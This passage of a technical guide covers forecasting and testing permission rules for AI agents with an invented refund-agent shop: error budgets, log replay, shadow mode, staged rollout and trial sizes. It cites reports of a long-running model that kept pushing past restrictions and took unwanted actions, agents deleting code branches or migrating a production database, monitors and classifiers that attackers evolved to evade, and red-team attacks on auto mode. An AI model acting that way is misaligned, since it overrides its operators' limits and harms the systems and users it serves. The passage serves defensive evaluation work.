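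A shared error budget works badly when one failure is far worse than the others, because it lets an operator offset that failure with routine successes. In the invented example, the live policy leaves 40 failures in the budget unused. If a leak of the whole customer database counted as one failure, the agent could leak it once a day for a month and still meet the objective. Fixing the refund software and halving the ordinary failures would make room for 30 more leaks.

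Giving severe harms more weight has limited benefit. If a leak counted as 20 failures, the 40 failures left in the budget would still allow two leaks a month. If it counted as more than 100, one leak would exhaust the budget, but the shared budget would then add little to a simple rule that any leak stops the agent.

Telukunta and colleagues make a similar argument about a different score. Their index of how well a company governs its agents gives most of the weight to the weakest area because, they argue, strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. But their error budget allows this kind of compensation, since fewer routine failures leave more room for policy breaches.

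It is better to keep the budget of 100 for failed tasks and set a separate limit for violations that the agent carried out. For moderate harms such as undue refunds, that limit can be a second budget, which the operator can compare with the first. With a recovery rate of 64.6% and correct refusals counted as good results, the hypothetical refund limit would add about 37 failed sessions and stop undue refunds in 30 sessions. A manager can judge whether that is a fair exchange if the two figures are kept separate.

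One confirmed severe harm, such as a leak, should stop the agent and start an investigation, however much of either budget remains. The operator would learn very little from a budget for such rare events. To show with 95% confidence that leaks affect fewer than one session in a million, the operator would need about three million independent sessions without a leak, or 25 years of the invented agent's traffic.

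## Checking the forecast against live traffic

The forecasts of 71, 106 and 166 failures in the invented example all depend on next month's sessions resembling last month's. The sessions won't match exactly, and some of the differences bias the forecasts in a predictable direction.

### How future sessions differ from recorded ones

| What changes | Forecast of lost work | Forecast of prevented harm |
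|---|---|---|
| The model or the tools | Direction unknown | Too high if a new tool falls outside the rule, otherwise unknown |
| Seasonal tasks | Too low before a busy season, too high after it | Direction unknown |
| Users adjust their requests | Too many blocks, effect on failures unknown | Too high if they get the same thing another way |
| Attackers adapt | Little effect | Too high |
| The live policy already prevents some actions | Little effect if every old rule stays | Too high if the candidate drops an old rule |

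A new model can change both the number of blocks and the recovery rate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. A persistent support agent would reach the refund limit more often than predicted from the records, but it might also find the staff queue more often. A new tool can weaken the rule. If the shop adds store credit and the limit covers only `issue_refund`, the agent can continue to make undue payments as credit.

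For seasonal tasks, the operator has to choose between a long period of records and a recent one. Williams and colleagues sampled a long period for their forecasts of model behaviour, partly to cover seasonal patterns, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have served better. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that. Their forecasts from WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. The age of the data may not fully explain the difference, because WildChat's users also differ from OpenAI's current ones in other ways. A shop could use last month's records for the forecast and last December's to see how much refunds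 grow at Christmas.

Users also adjust to the gate. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. If an operator forecasts thousands of new permission prompts, users may soon switch many of them off and lose the protection they provide. Customers of the invented shop can't change the settings, but they can learn to ask for a person straight away.

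Attackers adapt to new rules, so sessions recorded before a rule took effect contain only attacks aimed at older rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attacks on the company's models evolved as its defences improved, and that further testing found two broad kinds of attack to which its first classifiers were still vulnerable.

Actions missing from the log matter most when a candidate policy removes a restriction. If the live policy has forbidden refunds above $2,000 for the past year, the log contains no fraud above that amount, and the rule can look unnecessary. The replay can't show how much fraud the rule has discouraged or what would happen if the gate started allowing such refunds.

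### Rare harms and past incidents

Ordinary records contain a lot of legitimate work and very little serious harm, so they give a much better estimate of how often a rule blocks legitimate work than of how often it stops harm. Anthropic's 0.4% rate of wrong blocks for auto mode comes from 10,000 calls and has a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, if the calls are independent. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 harmful actions, and its interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says it had so few because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. The sample therefore excludes any harm that nobody noticed.

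A severe harm may not appear in the log. If one occurs in every 50,000 sessions, there is an 82% chance that the hypothetical month of 10,000 sessions contains none. OpenAI, which has far more traffic than most operators, says its own forecasts from past conversations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Past incidents can serve as a second test set. The operator applies the candidate policy to the record of each incident and checks whether the policy would have blocked the harmful action in time. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and in another, an agent tried to migrate a production database. Google tests its incident-response agents every night on a rolling set of recent real incidents, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. The staff who handle an incident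 also confirm or correct its suggested label, which keeps the set current without a separate labelling project.

An incident set shows what share of known harms a policy would stop, but not how often those harms occur. The set is also usually small, and a policy that blocks all ten incidents in a set of ten could still miss about a quarter of similar ones.

An operator can also easily write a rule that fits only the incidents in the set. Suppose the shop has paid five fraudulent refunds, all for coffee machines. A rule that blocks refunds on coffee machines would catch all five but would miss a fraudulent refund for a laptop. The operator can guard against this by writing the rule from older incidents and testing it on newer ones.

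Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen auto mode. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic reasonably takes this as a sign that the changes generalise, but it doesn't report whether they also blocked more harmless actions. An operator should check for this by running every such fix on ordinary records too.

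OpenAI also used past incidents to test a new monitor for its long-running model. After the model took unwanted actions during internal use, OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it for the user to examine. OpenAI then "replayed a small set of internal deployment environments" in which the model had misbehaved. The model acted again in these replays, so the test was re-execution. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that all those they missed were low severity.

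The post doesn't give the number of environments or a false-alarm rate, so the size of the improvement is unclear. OpenAI also warns that the model might not repeat the same action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. So a re-run without an alarm could mean either that the monitor missed something or that nothing bad happened. OpenAI then restored limited access and kept tuning the monitor to cut unnecessary interruptions. In the several weeks since, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

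### Shadow mode

Shadow mode runs the candidate policy on live traffic and logs its verdicts without enforcing them. This traffic includes current customers and new tools, and the policy can look up facts such as a parcel's status when they matter, so it can decide most of the sessions that a replay leaves undecided. But a refund that the policy would block still goes out. The agent never receives a refusal, so shadow mode can't improve the estimate of recovery after one.

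Pipelock puts a shadow phase between writing a policy and enforcing it. Waldrep says the proxy keeps enforcing the live policy while the candidate produces verdicts in parallel. The operator gets a signed report of every disagreement, marks each rule as enforce, capture-only or reject, and then makes the policy active. If the report contains too many disagreements, Waldrep suggests splitting the change into smaller ones. However, the command listed for this phase "replays captured observations", which means it runs the policy on stored records. Anyone choosing the tool for its access to live facts would need to check whether it evaluates live traffic or replays stored records.

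Even after this process, the agent can respond to a refusal in ways nobody expected. Waldrep claims that "the only surprises are the ones the operator already accepted", which may be true of the verdicts.

The shadow phase also needs different traffic from that used to write the policy. Pipelock drafts its candidate policy from requests it has observed. If such a policy allowed only what agents did in September, testing it on September's records would reveal almost no problems.

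*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow run of classifiers that check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The newest system ran on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The paper counts flags on all queries, but the rate for harmless queries is probably close to 0.05% because real requests for help with weapons should be rare. Neither publication gives the number of queries, so a reader can't calculate a confidence interval for the rate. The run also covered only one month, which included the Christmas holidays.

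### Staged enforcement

To find out how agents respond to real refusals, the operator has to enforce the policy on someone. A staged rollout starts with a small share of sessions and increases it if nothing goes wrong. Microsoft gives a sample rollout for Agent SRE. It is meant for a new version of an agent, but a policy could follow the same steps. At the invented traffic of 10,000 sessions a month, or about 14 an hour, it would look like this:

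| Stage | Duration | Invented sessions checked | Expected with a new block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, all traffic | 1 hour | 14 | 0.2 |
| 5% enforced | 2 hours | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| 25% enforced | 4 hours | 14 | 0.2 |
| 100% enforced | Indefinite | All | 5 a day |

There is about a 79% chance that no customer would encounter the new limit before it applied to everyone. These durations may suit a service with thousands of sessions an hour, but this shop would learn almost nothing from them.

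The sample reverses the rollout automatically if the burn rate exceeds 5, if any policy violation occurs or if costs look abnormal. The burn-rate condition works badly for the refund limit. Even if no blocked session recovered, the burn rate would be only 1.9, so the limit could use almost twice the error budget without being reversed. But in the 25% stage, a single failure among 14 sessions gives a burn rate of about 7 if the software measures that stage alone, which could reverse a good policy.

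A better plan is to count blocked sessions instead of hours. Suppose the operator expects 80% of the 130 successful sessions to recover. The other 26 would fail, as would the 20 that had failed anyway, so the expected failure rate is 46 out of 150, or 31%. The operator could stay at 25% until 30 sessions have been blocked, which would take about 24 days, and reverse the policy if 16 or more of them fail. At the expected failure rate, 16 or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time.

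If the new rule asks a person to approve an action instead of blocking it, the early stages of a rollout can make the rule look better than it is. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reversing the policy doesn't help customers it has already turned away, so the operator should keep a list of them and settle their cases by hand.

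### Random assignment and the size of a trial

A staged rollout can also measure the policy's effect if it assigns sessions to the policy at random and runs both groups at the same time. Without random assignment, the groups may differ for other reasons. Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those with riskier projects may have preferred manual approval. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference auto mode caused. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of sessions, and a model graded them.

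For the refund limit, assigning each customer to a policy is safer than assigning each session. A customer who is refused a refund may open another session, and if that session runs under the old policy, the customer gets the refund and the trial won't measure the limit's effect.

With a recovery rate of 80%, the limit would raise failures from 60 to 86 in 10,000 sessions, or from 0.6% to 0.86%. The number of sessions needed in each group is approximately

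n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.006 and p₂ is 0.0086. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 16,800 sessions per group. At 90% power, it is about 22,500.

| Invented trial, 95% confidence and 80% power | Total sessions | Months of traffic |
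|---|---|---|
| 50% under the candidate policy | 33,600 | 3.4 |
| 25% under the candidate policy | 48,800 | 4.9 |
| 5% under the candidate policy | 205,000 | 20.5 |
| 50%, comparing only sessions with a first block | 11,500 | 1.2 |

The last design is much faster because it leaves out the 98.5% of sessions that the limit doesn't affect. The gate computes both verdicts in both groups but enforces only the assigned one, so the operator knows which sessions under the old policy would have been blocked. Comparing failure rates of 13% and 31% takes about 86 sessions with a first block in each group. The comparison is valid only if the agent isn't told about the limit, since announcing a gate can change its behaviour from the first step. All these sample sizes assume independent sessions, so repeat customers would increase them.

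Detecting a rise is easier than showing that it fits the budget. If the trial of 33,600 sessions found exactly the expected rise of 0.26 percentage points, the 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.44. That interval excludes zero, but its upper end exceeds the 0.40 points the budget has room for, so the operator still couldn't be confident that the limit fits.

A rise that isn't statistically significant can be large enough to matter. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. An equal rise in the invented shop's failure rate would add 38 failed sessions a month, almost all of the 40 left in its budget.

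Random assignment is reasonable for a refund limit because the sessions under the old policy risk only some undue refunds. It would be a bad way to measure the benefit of a rule that protects the customer database, because it would leave half the sessions unprotected.

### Comparing the forecast with the result

The operator should write down the forecast, the definition of a failed session and the dates before enforcement begins, or it will be tempting to adjust them later. Afterwards, comparing the parts of the forecast is more useful than comparing the totals. Here is an invented first month of full enforcement, with the forecast based on 80% recovery:

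| Invented quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without a new block | 9,850 | 9,790 |
| Failures among them | 40 | 42 |
| Sessions with a new block | 150 | 210 |
| Failures among them | 46 (31%) | 63 (30%) |
| Total failures | 86 | 105 |

The total exceeds the budget of 100. There were 60 more blocked sessions than expected, which explains about 18 of the 19 extra failures. Blocked sessions failed at almost exactly the expected rate, but an operator who saw only the total might conclude that agents recover less often than expected. If sessions are independent, the increase in blocked sessions is unlikely to be chance.

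To find out where the extra blocks came from, the operator can replay the new policy on the sessions recorded under it. If the replay produces the same first blocks as the live gate, the records and the software are probably sound and the traffic has changed, perhaps because of a new product or a sale. Williams and colleagues, who checked their forecasts in a similar way, note that errors from the test setup and from changed traffic can partly cancel out, so a correct total doesn't prove that the setup was accurate or that the traffic stayed the same.

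The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple guess. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was under the previous model. Their method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8. Replay is likewise probably most useful for rules that have a large effect. For a rule that blocks almost nothing, assuming no change in failures may be just as accurate.

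Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier safety classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of the recorded conversations in WildChat. In production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%, so two systems with the same refusal rate on recorded data differed by a factor of almost two on live traffic. This is only a rough comparison, because the 0.1% was a setting and not a forecast, and WildChat isn't Anthropic's own traffic. An operator that replays its own logs should get a closer match.

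None of these publications compares a policy replay's forecast of lost work with the work lost after an operator enforced the policy on real users. *agent-risk* compared its forecasts with live runs, but in a sandbox and in simulated customer service. Williams and colleagues used real traffic, but they forecast the effect of a new model. Operators therefore have to build their own record of how accurate their replays are.

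In the invented case, the next replay should use more recent sessions and keep the 80% recovery rate. The operator shouldn't multiply every future count of blocks by 210/150 after a single miss, because next month's traffic may move the other way. After several policy changes, the operator can use the typical error of past forecasts to set a range for the next one. If past forecasts of extra failures were usually within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, the operator should treat a forecast of 26 as a range of roughly 17 to 39.

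Enforcement also changes the records available for the next replay. The new log contains real refusals, so the operator can measure the recovery rate directly, but it no longer shows what happens when large refunds go through. For a rule with modest risks, the operator can keep a small random group of customers under the old policy. A group with 5% of traffic would add only seven or eight large-refund sessions a month, so matching the trial's 86 per group would take most of a year.
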